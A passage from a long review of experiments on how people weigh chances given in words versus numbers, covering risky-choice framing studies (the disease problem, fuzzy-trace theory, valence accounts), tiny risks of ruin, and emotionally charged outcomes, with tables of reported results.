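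Most of these choices were easy, which makes the agreement less impressive. The low gambles had expected values of 4, 6 and 8 yuan, all below the sure 10, and the high ones had expected values of 16, 24 and 32, all above it. Someone who simply rejected the low gambles and accepted the high ones would make nearly the same choices as someone who calculated the expected values.

The choices allow one test of Wubin and Ren's theory. If people treat a 20% chance as 30%, a 20% chance of 40 yuan is worth 12 yuan to those who take money at face value, and they should accept it. The students should then have accepted at least a third of the low gambles. They accepted about one in seven whether they saw a number or a phrase, so a stand-in value of 30% is too high for them.

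In the recordings, words and numbers produced different electrical responses in the brain between 70 and 130 milliseconds after the probability appeared, but these responses did not vary with the size of the chance. After about 250 milliseconds the responses varied with the size of the chance, and in a similar way for both formats. Li and colleagues conclude that people first process the appearance of the probability and then its meaning, which is similar for words and numbers.

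But the format also affected the later responses at several electrodes, so the two kinds of processing were not fully separate. Because a low chance nearly always meant "decline" and a high chance "accept", the later responses may reflect the decision itself. Even if words and numbers end up with the same meaning in the brain, the recordings can't show whether that meaning is a number, a category or a sense of size.

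In experiments published in 2025, Milczarski, Borkowska and Białek used only verbal gambles to test whether people take more risks in a foreign language. They chose phrases over numbers partly because people may switch back to their native language when they think about numbers. They first asked 229 Polish speakers who knew English to translate 29 phrases into probabilities in both languages. Participants answered with a slider that did not display the percentage, so they could not round their answers. Their estimates differed significantly between the languages for 13 phrases, but some were higher in Polish and others in English, and the average difference was only about two percentage points.

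A second group of 281 people, mostly students in Wrocław, chose between 15 złoty for certain and a larger prize with a verbal chance of winning. Half of the group saw Polish phrases and the rest English ones. The researchers set each prize so that the gamble would be neutral, meaning that its expected value was also 15 złoty:

prize = 15 / average translation

The first group had translated "uncertain" as 24.5% on average, so the prize was 15/0.245, or about 61 złoty. Each person made eight such choices, then rolled a die to select one for real payment. People took the gamble about half the time in both languages, so there was no general risk aversion, though the researchers had expected it at least in Polish.

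A gamble built this way is neutral only for someone who translates the phrase as the average person does. Suppose five risk-neutral people take "uncertain" to mean 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 52.5%. The average is 24.5%, but only the last two should accept the gamble, because the other three think it is worth less than 15 złoty. The 40% acceptance rate would look like risk aversion even though none of the five is risk-averse. If interpretations were skewed the other way, a risk-averse group could look neutral.

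The phrase may also change what people think of the prize. Nakamura (2023), in *Does "never" implicate a larger reward than "possible"?*, told 103 Japanese students only a gamble's chance of winning and asked them to guess the prize. They guessed larger prizes when winning was less likely. They also guessed larger prizes for negative phrases, such as "not certain", than for positive phrases with the same estimated probability. Someone who expects a large prize after reading "uncertain" may therefore find 61 złoty disappointing. Nakamura did not test whether such expectations matter once people know the prize.

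A more basic problem is that averaging could hide the fourfold pattern. People who accepted 70% of the unlikely gambles and 30% of the likely ones could accept half overall. The main analysis tested the effects of language, numeracy and differences in translation, but did not separate unlikely wins from likely ones. The experiment also had no group with numerical probabilities, so it can't show that words made people less risk-averse.

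### Lower prices for likely wins

Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, included both formats. They recruited 200 people in Britain and randomly assigned 149 to phrases and 51 to percentages. The phrases came from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Participants drew a lottery ticket that could pay 200 pence and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A computer then made a random offer between 0 and 200 pence. If the offer was above their price, they sold the ticket at the offered price. Otherwise they kept it. Under this rule, participants could lose but never gain by naming a false price.

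| Phrase | Percentage | Expected value | Average price, words | Average price, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% | 2p | 76p | 75p |
| Unlikely | 25% | 50p | 89p | 98p |
| About as likely as not | 50% | 100p | 109p | 120p |
| Likely | 75% | 150p | 140p | 154p |
| Virtually certain | 99% | 198p | 163p | 173p |

People asked for less when the chance was given in words than in numbers, at every level except the lowest. For a 75% chance, they appeared slightly risk-seeking on average with the number and risk-averse with the word. The differences for the three highest levels were only marginally significant in the whole sample, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.10.

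Some of these differences could come from how people translated the phrases into numbers, since they took "likely" to mean 69% on average. Bodenberger and Thommes therefore compared the numerical group with only those people who translated each phrase roughly as intended, and also matched the groups for age and gender. For "likely", this left 61 of the 149 people, whose translations averaged 76%, and the price difference grew to 23 pence. For "about as likely as not", the difference was 14 pence. Both differences were statistically significant. Mistranslation alone therefore seems an unlikely explanation, although the remaining people may differ from the others in ways that the matching missed, and they gave their translations only after they had set all their prices.

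Bodenberger and Thommes think people dislike the vagueness of words, which would contradict the 1988 bids. Heath and Tversky's theory might reconcile the two. They propose that people dislike a bet when they feel ignorant of something they could in principle know. An experimenter who calls a win "likely" seems to be withholding the exact figure, whereas people who bid on their own phrases in 1988 may not have felt that anything was missing. But the forecasters in the 1990 experiment also knew more than they could express in a phrase, and that did not lower the average bids, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

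The distribution of prices is more useful for judging substitution than the averages. When people saw "75%", the most common price was about 150 pence, the expected value. When they saw "likely", there was no clear peak at 150, and a smaller peak appeared at 100. Many people who saw the percentage apparently multiplied it by the prize. They cannot have replaced it with "likely" first, or their prices would have looked like those of the verbal group. For an even chance, where the phrase makes the calculation just as easy as the number does, both groups most often asked for 100 pence.

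When a win was unlikely, people asked for nearly the same price in both formats, and that price was strangely high. They wanted about 75 pence for a ticket with an expected value of 2 pence. That is 37% of the prize, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's students valued a 1% chance of $200 at only 5% of the prize. The verbal group's interpretation of "exceptionally unlikely" doesn't explain the high price, because half of them took it to mean 5% or less, which would make the ticket worth at most 10 pence to them. Some sellers may have been holding out for a good offer, since the random offers averaged 100 pence, and people with low numeracy scores asked for the most.

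Negative phrases should also have lowered the prices of unlikely wins. Prices were lower with "unlikely", but the difference was too small to be reliable, and with "exceptionally unlikely" there was practically no difference. Bodenberger and Thommes suggest that a liking for vagueness at low probabilities may have cancelled out the effect of the negative wording, but their experiment can't separate the two effects.

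### Asking people how sure they feel

Researchers can ask people to express their own uncertainty in words or in numbers, instead of varying how the experimenter states a chance. They can then see which answers better match people's decisions. If people decide by concepts, the verbal answers should match better.

*Measuring Psychological Uncertainty* (Windschitl and Wells, 1996) reports three experiments comparing verbal answers, such as "very likely", with numerical ones, such as "80% chance". The verbal answers shifted more in response to changes meant to affect how sure people felt. They also better predicted people's preferences among uncertain options and their intentions. Windschitl and Wells think that asking for a number makes people reason by rules, whereas a verbal scale captures the more intuitive thinking behind many decisions.

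This is some of the best support for substitution from comparisons of words and numbers, because it connects verbal concepts to individuals' preferences. But the participants were estimating chances themselves, and people who have never calculated a probability have little reason to rely on one, whereas people judging a gamble with a stated 5% chance are given the number.

A later raffle experiment by Windschitl and Wells comes closer to that situation, because people could work out the odds. As *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* (2023) describes it, a person holds 22 tickets and other people hold 56, so the chance of winning is 22/78, or 28%. How sure people felt of winning and what they decided both depended on whether one rival held many of the other tickets or several rivals held similar numbers. The numerical probabilities they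 gave did not change.

Windschitl and Weber found in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%* that even an expert's numerical forecast can feel more or less certain depending on the context. Participants read the forecast with a description of the event, and their answers on non-numerical scales varied with the description. An event could feel more certain because it seemed typical of its setting.

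These results suggest that people's impression of a chance differs from the number they know and can influence what they do. The results do not fit a fixed table that assigns each percentage to one category.

The explanation that numbers make people think more deliberately has less support. In his dissertation, *Investigating people's uncertainty without changing it*, Windschitl (1996) asked some participants for a numerical estimate before they made a decision, others for a verbal estimate, and others for no estimate. If giving a number makes people more deliberate, the first group should have decided differently from the others. Five experiments, including one with real betting, did not support this prediction. Verbal answers may therefore predict preferences better than numerical ones for a more mundane reason, such as the similarity between a scale from "unlikely" to "likely" and the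 rough scales on which people often report preferences and intentions.

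## Experiments that remove numbers or parts of the options

People can translate a phrase such as "likely" back into a rough number, but "some chance" gives them almost no information about how big the chance is. If people given only words this vague still avoid risk in one problem and seek it in another, exact numbers can't be the cause. Psychologists have tested this mainly with the disease problem, by replacing its numbers or leaving out parts of its options.

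Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave the problem to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia in short classroom questionnaires. Of the 152 students who read the gain version, 72% chose to save 200 of the 600 people for certain rather than take a one-third chance of saving everyone. Of the 155 who read the loss version, 22% chose 400 certain deaths over a one-third chance that nobody would die.

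Tversky and Kahneman explain this with their numerical curves. Each additional life saved adds less value, so saving 600 people is worth less than three times as much as saving 200, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth less than saving 200 for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths are less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 certain deaths. With the curves they fitted to choices about money in 1992, the gamble is worth 88% as much as the certain option in the gain version and is 81% as bad in the loss version.

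The effect is reliable but usually smaller than in the original 1981 experiment. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss. The difference is 22 percentage points, compared with 50 in 1981. Data from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries also show a clear effect.

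### Replacing the numbers with "some"

Reyna and Brainerd took the numbers out in *Fuzzy-trace theory and framing effects in choice* (1991). Reyna describes three versions, which look like this when the options are about saving lives:

| What they removed | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 200 saved | Some probability of saving 600, a higher probability of saving none |
| Outcomes | Some saved | 1/3 probability of saving many, 2/3 probability of saving none |
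| Both | Some saved | Some probability of saving some, some probability of saving none |

The framing effect appeared in all three versions and was largest when both kinds of number were missing. Reyna argues that this is evidence against any theory that explains the effect with numerical curves, because such curves can only be applied to numbers. People who read only "some" could still treat lives saved as gains and deaths as losses, and dislike losses more. Reyna accepts that this might produce an effect without numbers, but it doesn't explain why the effect grew when they were removed. A dislike of vagueness doesn't explain the results either, because people preferred the vaguer option in some versions and still had strong preferences when both options were vague.

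However, the growth is weaker evidence than it seems. In the original gain problem, taking the gamble could save 600 people instead of 200. Once both figures become "some", the gamble offers at best what the other option provides for certain. In the loss version, the certain option becomes as bad as the gamble's worst outcome. Someone who imagined the same number for every "some" and then calculated expected values would always take the certain option for gains and the gamble for losses. The versions that remove only the probabilities or only the outcomes are better evidence, because the gamble's best outcome is still better than the certain option.

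A larger effect without numbers is also hard to explain with a strict form of substitution. If people had already replaced 200 and 600 with "some" in the original problem, making that replacement for them would change nothing, so the numbers must have been reducing the effect. Fuzzy-trace theory can explain this by its comparison of "more" and "less", which is a tie when the gamble offers more lives at lower odds. When both options offer "some", the certain option also wins this comparison.

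Reyna also cites the finding that the framing effect disappears when people learn that the option they choose will be applied many times. A gamble repeated many times is almost certain to save some people, so the contrast between saving some and saving none disappears. But such a gamble also saves close to 200 people per round on average, so someone who thinks only about expected values should also be indifferent between the options.

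### Deleting half of the gamble

The gamble in the gain version has two parts, a one-third chance that 600 people are saved and a two-thirds chance that no one is. According to prospect theory, the second part adds nothing to the gamble's value, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero, so deleting it should not change people's choices. According to fuzzy-trace theory, the whole effect depends on the second part, because without it people don't read that the gamble might save "none".

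Broniatowski and Reyna (2015), in *Formalizing Risky Choice with a Logistic Model of Fuzzy Trace Theory*, derive the prediction from the votes in their model. Without the zero part, people choose between saving 200 and a one-third chance of saving 600. Both options offer some chance that some people live, so the categorical vote is 0. The ordinal and interval votes are also 0, as in the standard problem, so the model predicts no framing effect.

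If the experimenter instead deletes the chance of saving 600, people choose between saving 200 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Both the categorical and the ordinal comparison now favour the certain option. The expected values still tie, because the gamble itself hasn't changed. Since two comparisons favour the certain option instead of one, the effect should be twice as strong. In the experiments that Broniatowski and Reyna analysed, the number measuring its strength in their formula averaged 1.2 for this version and 0.6 for the standard one.

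Kühberger and Tanner ran all three versions in 2010 with 558 people in the United States and Europe. The four scenarios were about environmental problems, such as contaminated water and a disease in fish. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports their results, which the table compares with the values the voting formula gives for a strength of 0.6 per vote and no general taste for risk.

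| Version | Chose the gamble, gains | Chose the gamble, losses | Formula, gains | Formula, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30% | 61% | 35% | 65% |
| Zero part deleted | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| Only zero part shown | 23% | 78% | 23% | 77% |

The match is very close, but Broniatowski and Reyna estimated the 0.6 partly from this experiment, so the match isn't independent confirmation. In a preregistered replication with 1,119 people in China, Zhou and colleagues confirmed the main findings. The findings also held in two further studies, in which they varied the probability and gave one option a higher expected value than the other.

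Only deleting the zero part distinguishes the two theories. Zhou and colleagues point out that prospect theory also predicts a large effect when the zero part is shown alone, because someone who takes the description literally sees a gamble that can produce only zero.

Reyna and Brainerd also tested whether readers' guesses about the missing information could explain the results. "A one-third chance that 600 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens otherwise. A reader might suppose that a few people would survive in that case too, which makes the gamble look better. In the loss version, a reader might suppose that a few people would die even if the worst didn't happen, which makes the gamble look worse. Together these guesses would shrink the framing effect even if the contrast between "some" and "none" had no influence. Reyna and Brainerd therefore gave the missing part in the introduction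 to the problem and tested participants afterwards. Reyna reports that the pattern was the same.

### Eighteen versions of one choice

The standard problem contains another mismatch because its certain option describes only part of the outcome. The gain version mentions only the 200 people who live, and the loss version mentions only the 400 who die. People may therefore be responding to the part they read. DeKay and Dou tested this in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024), with 906 people online and 521 students. They described each option by its good aspect, its bad aspect or both, which gave nine versions for gains and nine for losses. The framing effect grew, disappeared or reversed depending on which gain and loss versions they compared.

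DeKay repeated the experiment in 2024 with 1,697 American adults whose gender, race, region and income closely matched the census. Each person saw one of the 18 versions in four scenarios, which put 3,000 people, 24,000 acres of crops, $15,000 of investments or 7,200 animals at risk. The options always had equal expected values. DeKay and Dou had always listed the certain option first, so DeKay varied the order at random. The table uses the numbers from the original disease problem to describe six pairs of versions.

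| Certain option (gains / losses) | Gamble mentions (gains / losses) | Chose the gamble, gains | Chose the gamble, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 saved / 400 die | Both parts (standard problem) | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| 200 saved / 400 die | None saved / none die | 11.3% | 82.3% |
| 200 saved / 400 die | 600 saved / 600 die | 36.7% | 29.6% |
| Both aspects | Both parts | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| 400 not saved / 200 do not die | Both parts | 35.2% | 25.5% |
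| 400 not saved / 200 do not die | 600 saved / 600 die | 62.0% | 20.7% |

The results of the deletion tests broadly match the predictions of fuzzy-trace theory. When only the zero part of the gamble was shown, the difference in how often people gambled for losses and for gains rose from 24 to 71 percentage points. When the zero part was removed, the difference disappeared, and people gambled slightly less for losses than for gains. But the increase was larger than the voting model predicts. On the scale used in the model's formula, the effect calculated from these percentages more than tripled, when it should have doubled.

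These participants were also more cautious than Tversky and Kahneman's students. Slightly fewer than half of them gambled even in the standard loss problem, so the loss wording made them less risk-averse but did not make most of them risk-seeking.

The most surprising result came from the versions that describe both options in full. Saying that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not gives the same information as saying that 200 will not die and 400 will. Earlier studies had typically found no framing effect with these versions, but in DeKay's comparison of 477 people, participants chose the gamble 25.0% of the time with gains and 34.9% with losses. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four scenarios. DeKay and Dou had seen the same difference, but in only 97 people. The earlier studies may have found no effect because they were small, typically with fewer than 100 people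 for these versions, though many also took place in other countries.

Fuzzy-trace theory doesn't predict this difference between the gain and loss wordings. When the description of the certain option also includes the people who are not saved, some categorical comparisons favour that option and others favour the gamble. These comparisons should cancel out in both wordings.

### Mentioning good or bad aspects

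In 2015, Tombu and Mandel proposed a rival theory, the explicated valence account. In their account, people judge an option by whether its description mentions something good, something bad or both, without using the concepts "some" and "none". DeKay and Dou scored an option +1 if its description mentions only the good aspect, −1 if it mentions only the bad aspect and 0 if it mentions both. The predicted preference for the gamble is its score minus that of the certain option.

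In the standard gain problem, "200 people will be saved" scores +1 and the gamble scores 0, so the difference (gamble minus certain option) is −1 and favours the certain option. In the loss problem, "400 people will die" scores −1, so the difference is +1 and favours the gamble. Deleting the zero part of the gamble makes the two options' scores equal in both problems, which removes the effect. Showing only the zero part produces differences of −2 and +2, which enlarges it. The account therefore predicts the same deletion results as fuzzy-trace theory, so those results can't be used to show that people think in terms of "some" and "none".

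In the last row of the table, the certain option reads "400 people will not be saved" and the gamble reads "a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved". The difference is +2 in favour of the gamble, which received 62.0% of the choices. The problem is still about saving people, so the word "saved" doesn't make people cautious by itself. In the matching loss version, the difference is −2, and the gamble received only 20.7% of the choices. The account predicts this reversal, but prospect theory doesn't, because it has no rule for negations such as "not saved".

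Ratings of single options support the same conclusion. Kühberger describes a 2013 experiment in which he and Gradl had people rate each option separately. The wording changed ratings of the certain option but had little effect on ratings of the gamble. The scores imply this result because, in the standard problem, the certain option goes from +1 to −1 while the gamble stays at 0.

The simple scores don't fully explain the framing effect. They predict no effect when both options have full descriptions. When DeKay compared gain and loss versions with the same difference in scores, the odds of gambling were still about twice as high in the loss versions.

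### "At least 200 people"

Another explanation assumes that people think about numbers, but not the numbers the experimenter intended. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, since the sentence doesn't rule out more survivors, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will. Suppose someone expects about 250 survivors from the first sentence and about 450 deaths from the second. The gamble, which is described with both outcomes and their probabilities, still averages 200 people saved and 400 deaths. This person should choose the certain option for gains and the gamble for losses, without distorting any number or using any category.

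David Mandel tested the "at least" reading in experiments published in 2014. He found no reliable framing effect when the certain option specified "exactly" 200 or 400 people, and a larger effect than usual when it specified "at least" that many. But Simmons and Nelson reported in 2013 that the effect still occurs with the word "exactly". Chick, Reyna and Corbin also found a framing effect in 2016 among people they had trained to treat the numbers as exact. The "at least" reading probably contributes to the effect for some people, but the effect doesn't depend on it.

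DeKay's 18 versions can't distinguish this explanation from the explicated valence account in its simplest form. Mentioning only survivors invites people to imagine more survivors, and mentioning only deaths invites them to imagine more deaths. If imagining more survivors counts as +1 and imagining more deaths as −1, the two accounts make the same predictions for every version.

The fit was better in a variant where the wording of the gamble and the wording of the certain option could differ in influence, and the gamble's wording had almost twice as much. This is hard to reconcile with Mandel's finding that fewer people read "at least" into incomplete gambles than into incomplete certain options. An "at least" reading also does not readily explain why the 25.0% and 34.9% for full descriptions in DeKay's table differ, since full descriptions leave nothing open to that reading.

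### From categories to degrees

DeKay could account for that difference by allowing some bad news to be worse than other bad news. "400 people will not be saved" and "no people will be saved" are both negative, and the simple scores treat them alike. But the first implies that 200 people survive. DeKay therefore shrinks the effect of negations in the certain option with a factor f. If V is the option's original score, its new score is

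f × V + (1 − f) for gains, and f × V − (1 − f) for losses.

The gamble keeps its original score. DeKay estimated f at 0.61. In the gain version, "200 people will be saved" still scores +1, while "400 people will not be saved" rises from −1 to about −0.2. The fully described certain option now scores 0.39 (slightly good) for gains and −0.39 (slightly bad) for losses. The framing effect with full descriptions should therefore be 39% as large as in the standard problem. The observed difference of 9.9 percentage points is 42% of the standard 23.7.

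The following table compares how well several models fit all the choices. The models have no separate term for whether a problem is about gains or losses, because such a term would let a model fit a framing effect without explaining it. A lower BIC is better.

| Model | BIC |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy-trace theory, "none saved" better than "some not saved" | 7,750 |
| Explicated valence account, simple scores | 7,619 |
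| Fuzzy-trace theory, neither of the two better | 7,600 |
| "At least" reading, separate influence for each option | 7,600 |
| Fuzzy-trace theory, "some not saved" better than "none saved" | 7,581 |
| Explicated valence account, weaker negations | 7,527 |

The version of fuzzy-trace theory with the worst fit follows from statements Broniatowski and Reyna made in their fuller account of the model, though they did not point this out. It oddly implies that saving no one is better than failing to save some. Reversing that order makes fuzzy-trace theory fit better than the simple valence scores, and the explicated valence account fits best only when its categories have degrees. These data therefore don't favour "good and bad" over "some and none" in general.

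DeKay had not preregistered the winning model, and estimated f from the same choices used to test it. But the model also outperformed the other valence and fuzzy-trace models on DeKay and Dou's earlier data, even with f fixed at 0.61, and again left no unexplained framing effect. The extra parameter therefore probably did not just fit noise.

From these results DeKay concludes that fuzzy-trace theory and the explicated valence account would benefit from being more continuous and less categorical. A better theory might measure how positive or negative a description seems, based on both its words and its numbers. One such proposal already exists. According to *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior*, Wallin and colleagues showed that people's choices depend on how much more pleasant the words in one option seem than those in the other.

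This is a problem for strict substitution. If people replaced each description with "bad" and gave everything bad the same value, "400 not saved" and "none saved" would count the same. Wubin and Ren's theory has the same problem with 5% and 30% chances. In both cases, people seem to notice the position on the scale as well as the category.

### Mostly moderate chances

The categories in these experiments describe outcomes as "some" or "none", or as good or bad. The size of the chance plays only a minor part. DeKay's gambles had a 25%, 33%, 40% or 50% chance of the better outcome, but each chance appeared in a different scenario, so comparing them would mix up the effect of the chance with that of the topic. Kühberger notes that most framing problems use chances of one-third and two-thirds.

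Gosling and Moutier (2017), in *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, directly varied the chance of keeping the full amount. They told 96 students in Paris that they had received €50 and could either keep part of it or gamble it all on a wheel of fortune. In one problem, the certain option was to keep €15 in the gain version and to lose €35 in the loss version. In the students' first choices, a 70% chance of keeping everything produced a large framing effect, with 29% gambling in the gain version and 79% in the loss version. A 30% chance produced no effect, with 46% and 42% gambling.

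If people only contrasted "some" with "none", the two chances should have produced the same effect. But each figure comes from only about 24 students. The disease problem also reliably produces a framing effect with a one-third chance, so the missing effect at 30% may be due more to this task than to the size of the chance.

A high stand-in value for "a small chance" would reverse the effect, because people would overvalue a small chance of saving everyone and overestimate a small chance of losing everyone. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weighting curve predicts the same reversal, but the meta-analysis that Kühberger cites did not find it at low probabilities. This is some evidence against both ideas. It would be stronger if more of the problems used chances that people call small. Judging by Kucharski's quiz, people do not call a one-third chance small.

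## Experiments on tiny probabilities and on large or vivid outcomes

People can easily picture a one-third chance, so they have little need to replace it with a phrase. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is much harder to picture, and an outcome such as ruin or severe pain is hard to express as a sum of money. If people ever replace numbers with concepts, they should be most likely to do so for risks and outcomes like these.

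### A tiny risk of losing everything

In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) gave 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points each, worth 10 cents per thousand. Each person chose between a safer and a riskier option. For about half of them, the safer option was a 50% chance of gaining 5 points, with no possible loss. The riskier option offered larger gains but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out all their points. For the other participants, both options could wipe out all their points, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 for the safer option and 15 in 10,000 for the riskier one.

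Perfors and Van Dam set the gains so that the riskier option had the higher expected value for people with fewer than 5,000 points, and the riskless option had the higher expected value for people with more. A 1 in 1,000 risk of losing 5,000 points is an average loss of 5 points, so the gains from the riskier option must have averaged about 5 points more than those from the riskless one. The risk is therefore worth taking for someone with 3,000 points, whose expected loss is only 3 points, but not for someone with 7,000, whose expected loss is 7.

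The participants did not choose this way. Their point totals made no detectable difference to their choices, but whether the safer option carried any risk did. Judging by the reported test statistics, about 56% chose the safer option when it was free of risk. When both options could ruin them, about 69% chose the riskier one, although its risk was 15 times as high as the safer option's.

Substitution explains this. If only one option carries "a tiny risk of losing everything", people have a reason to avoid it. If both do, the risk is described the same way for each, so people choose the larger gain. Losing 3,000 points and losing 7,000 are also both described as losing "everything". Perfors and Van Dam similarly conclude that people notice whether there is a risk but not how large it is.

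Theories that use numerical probabilities have more trouble explaining these results. People disregarded an increase in risk from 1 to 15 in 10,000 but reacted to a smaller one, from zero to 10 in 10,000. On the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to losses in 1992, the two increases add almost the same weight, 0.009 and 0.008. For someone with 5,000 points, either increase should therefore feel like a loss of more than 40 points, so the curve predicts a strong preference for the safer option in both cases. Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that the curve was accurate at probabilities this low, however. Leland's similarity judgments don't explain the results either if people judge similarity by the difference between probabilities, because zero and 10 in 10,000 should then have looked at least as similar as 1 and 15 in 10,000. People apparently treat "no risk" as a separate category.

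A fixed stand-in value for tiny risks doesn't explain people's choices well. In Kucharski's quiz, the typical answer for "almost no chance" was 2%. At that value, someone with 5,000 points would lose 100 points on average by taking the risk, so hardly anyone should accept it for a slightly larger gain. Yet about 44% accepted the 1 in 1,000 risk when the other option was riskless. Many of them may have treated it as zero. The two groups differed by about 25 percentage points, so the category "some risk" may have decided the choice for only a minority.

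In a second experiment, with 485 new participants, Perfors and Van Dam made ruin ten times as likely. For someone with 5,000 points, the expected loss from ruin rose from 5 points to 50, and the safer option now had by far the higher expected value for everyone. People still tended to choose the safer option when it was riskless. When both options could ruin them, a small majority again chose the riskier one.

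All participants also chose a policy for 2,000 plays of the game before learning the outcome of their single choice. Over that many plays, a risk of 15 in 10,000 has a 95% chance of occurring at least once, compared with 18% for a risk of 1 in 10,000. Fewer than one in five people chose to switch between the options as their points changed. Among the rest, participants in the first experiment still slightly preferred the riskier option when both options could ruin them. This preference disappeared in the second experiment, which suggests people had registered the difference between the risks to some extent.

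The stakes were very low. No bonus exceeded $2.58, and a gain of 5 points was worth a twentieth of a cent, so people can hardly have been thinking about money. The options also used the words "lose everything", so participants didn't have to come up with the concept "everything" themselves. The number of points was always visible, but the label may have drawn attention away from it. Perfors and Van Dam planned a follow-up that would state the points instead. Only about 50 people in each group started with any given number of points, so a modest effect of the starting number could have gone unnoticed.

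### Outcomes that arouse strong feelings

When an outcome is frightening or exciting, people may pay less attention to its probability without replacing it with a phrase. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, propose that feelings about outcomes partly explain why the probability weighting curve is bent. If so, the curve should be more bent for outcomes that arouse strong feelings than for those that don't, even if people value both at the same amount of money.

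Rottenstreich and Hsee report a reversal of preferences that fits this prediction. People preferred a prize that arouses little feeling to a more emotional one when they could have either for certain, but preferred the emotional prize when the chance of winning was low. Fixed categories can't explain this reversal. If "a small chance" has one stand-in value, it reduces the worth of both prizes by the same factor, so people should still prefer the prize they would choose for certain.

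However, the reversal did not replicate in a large international project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which tested whether emotionally attractive options gain appeal when they are uncertain. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classifies the result as a failure and lists no other attempt. The difference in *Many Labs 2* was statistically significant but tiny, and in the opposite direction to the one predicted, with an odds ratio of 0.87. If half of the people had chosen the emotional prize when it was certain, that ratio would mean that about 47% chose it when it was uncertain. This result seriously weakens the claim about attractive prizes, but is less informative about pain and fear.

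It also matters whether strong feelings distort the weight people give a probability or make them ignore it. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula with g = 0.61, a 99% chance has about 16 times the weight of a 1% chance. If a frightening outcome lowered g to 0.4, a value chosen here for illustration, the 99% chance would still have about six times the weight. Someone who ignored probability altogether would pay as much to escape a 1% chance of a shock as a 99% chance.

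In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argues that people with intense emotions focus on how bad an outcome would be and think too little about how likely it is. The argument relies partly on Rottenstreich and Hsee and predates the failed replication of their work. Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability often matter to people, though less than they should, and that people pay more attention to probability when ignoring it would leave them much worse off. For example, an unpublished study by Matthew Harrington found that frequent flyers would give up less money and waiting time to reduce the small risk of an air disaster.

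*A shocking experiment* provides some evidence of distorted weights. It used lotteries over painful electric shocks and found prominent probability weighting. People's preferences also tended to depend on more than the ratio between the chances, as they do in Leland's examples with $3,000 and $6,000. But someone who neglected probability and gave every uncertain shock the same weight would also overweight small chances and underweight large ones. To rule out such neglect, researchers have to look at how steeply the weights rise between the extremes.

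In *The influence of fear in decisions*, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009) added a catastrophic outcome to a lottery and found evidence that fear made some participants focus on it excessively.

To distinguish the effects of fear from those of verbal categories, an experiment would need to test several probabilities with both a frightening outcome and a small amount of money. If people sort 1% and 5% into the category "small", they should treat the two alike whether they risk a shock or the loss of $20. Fear should make them less sensitive to probability only when they risk the shock, but it could do so from 1% to 99%, across the boundaries between "small", "medium" and "large". Perfors and Van Dam's results fit categories better than fear, since the amounts at stake were trivial, but the researchers did not ask participants how they felt.

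### A gamble that improves when it gets worse

Feelings can also affect how people judge ordinary sums of money. In *The Affect Heuristic and the Attractiveness of Simple Gambles*, Bateman, Dent and colleagues (2007) asked students to rate a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 on a scale from 0 to 20. Other students rated the same gamble with a loss of 5 cents if they didn't win. The loss makes the gamble strictly worse, lowering its expected value from $1.75 to $1.71. Adding it raised the average rating from 9.4 to 14.9 at the University of Oregon.

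Bateman and colleagues found the same effect in Britain, using pounds and pence, and at a university in New York State. At the New York university, they also tried two other changes to the gamble.

| Prize, with a 7 in 36 chance | Otherwise | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| $9 | Win nothing | 8.7 |
| $9 | Lose 5 cents | 12.2 |
| $9 | Win 5 cents | 11.4 |
| $90 | Win nothing | 10.5 |

Adding 5 cents to the losing outcome worked nearly as well as subtracting 5 cents, so the effect doesn't depend on the thrill of a possible loss. Multiplying the prize by ten did not produce a significant increase.

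Bateman and colleagues favour an explanation based on evaluability, an idea from the psychologist Christopher Hsee. A number is evaluable if people can tell how good or bad it is without comparing it with something else. In Hsee's example, one second-hand music dictionary has 10,000 entries and looks new, while another has 20,000 and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay more for the one with more entries. Among people who saw only one, those shown the dictionary that looked new would pay more, because anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

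A probability is fairly easy to judge because it lies between fixed limits, so people can see that 7 in 36 is a poor chance. It is harder to judge how good $9 is, but it looks excellent next to a loss of 5 cents. People who see the gambles with and without the loss side by side don't need the loss for comparison, and they should notice that it makes the gamble worse. In a test of this, 44 British students rated the gamble without the loss 13.1 on average and the one with it 9.8.

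The effect also appears when people make choices instead of giving ratings. When Oregon students could choose between the gamble and a sure $2, 33% of those who saw the plain gamble took it, compared with 61% of those who saw the one with the loss, even though the chance of winning was the same. Everyone who gambled was risk-seeking, since $2 is more than the expected value of either gamble. Adults in Aberdeen responded similarly when offered a sure £2, but the loss made little difference when the sure amount was $4 or £4.

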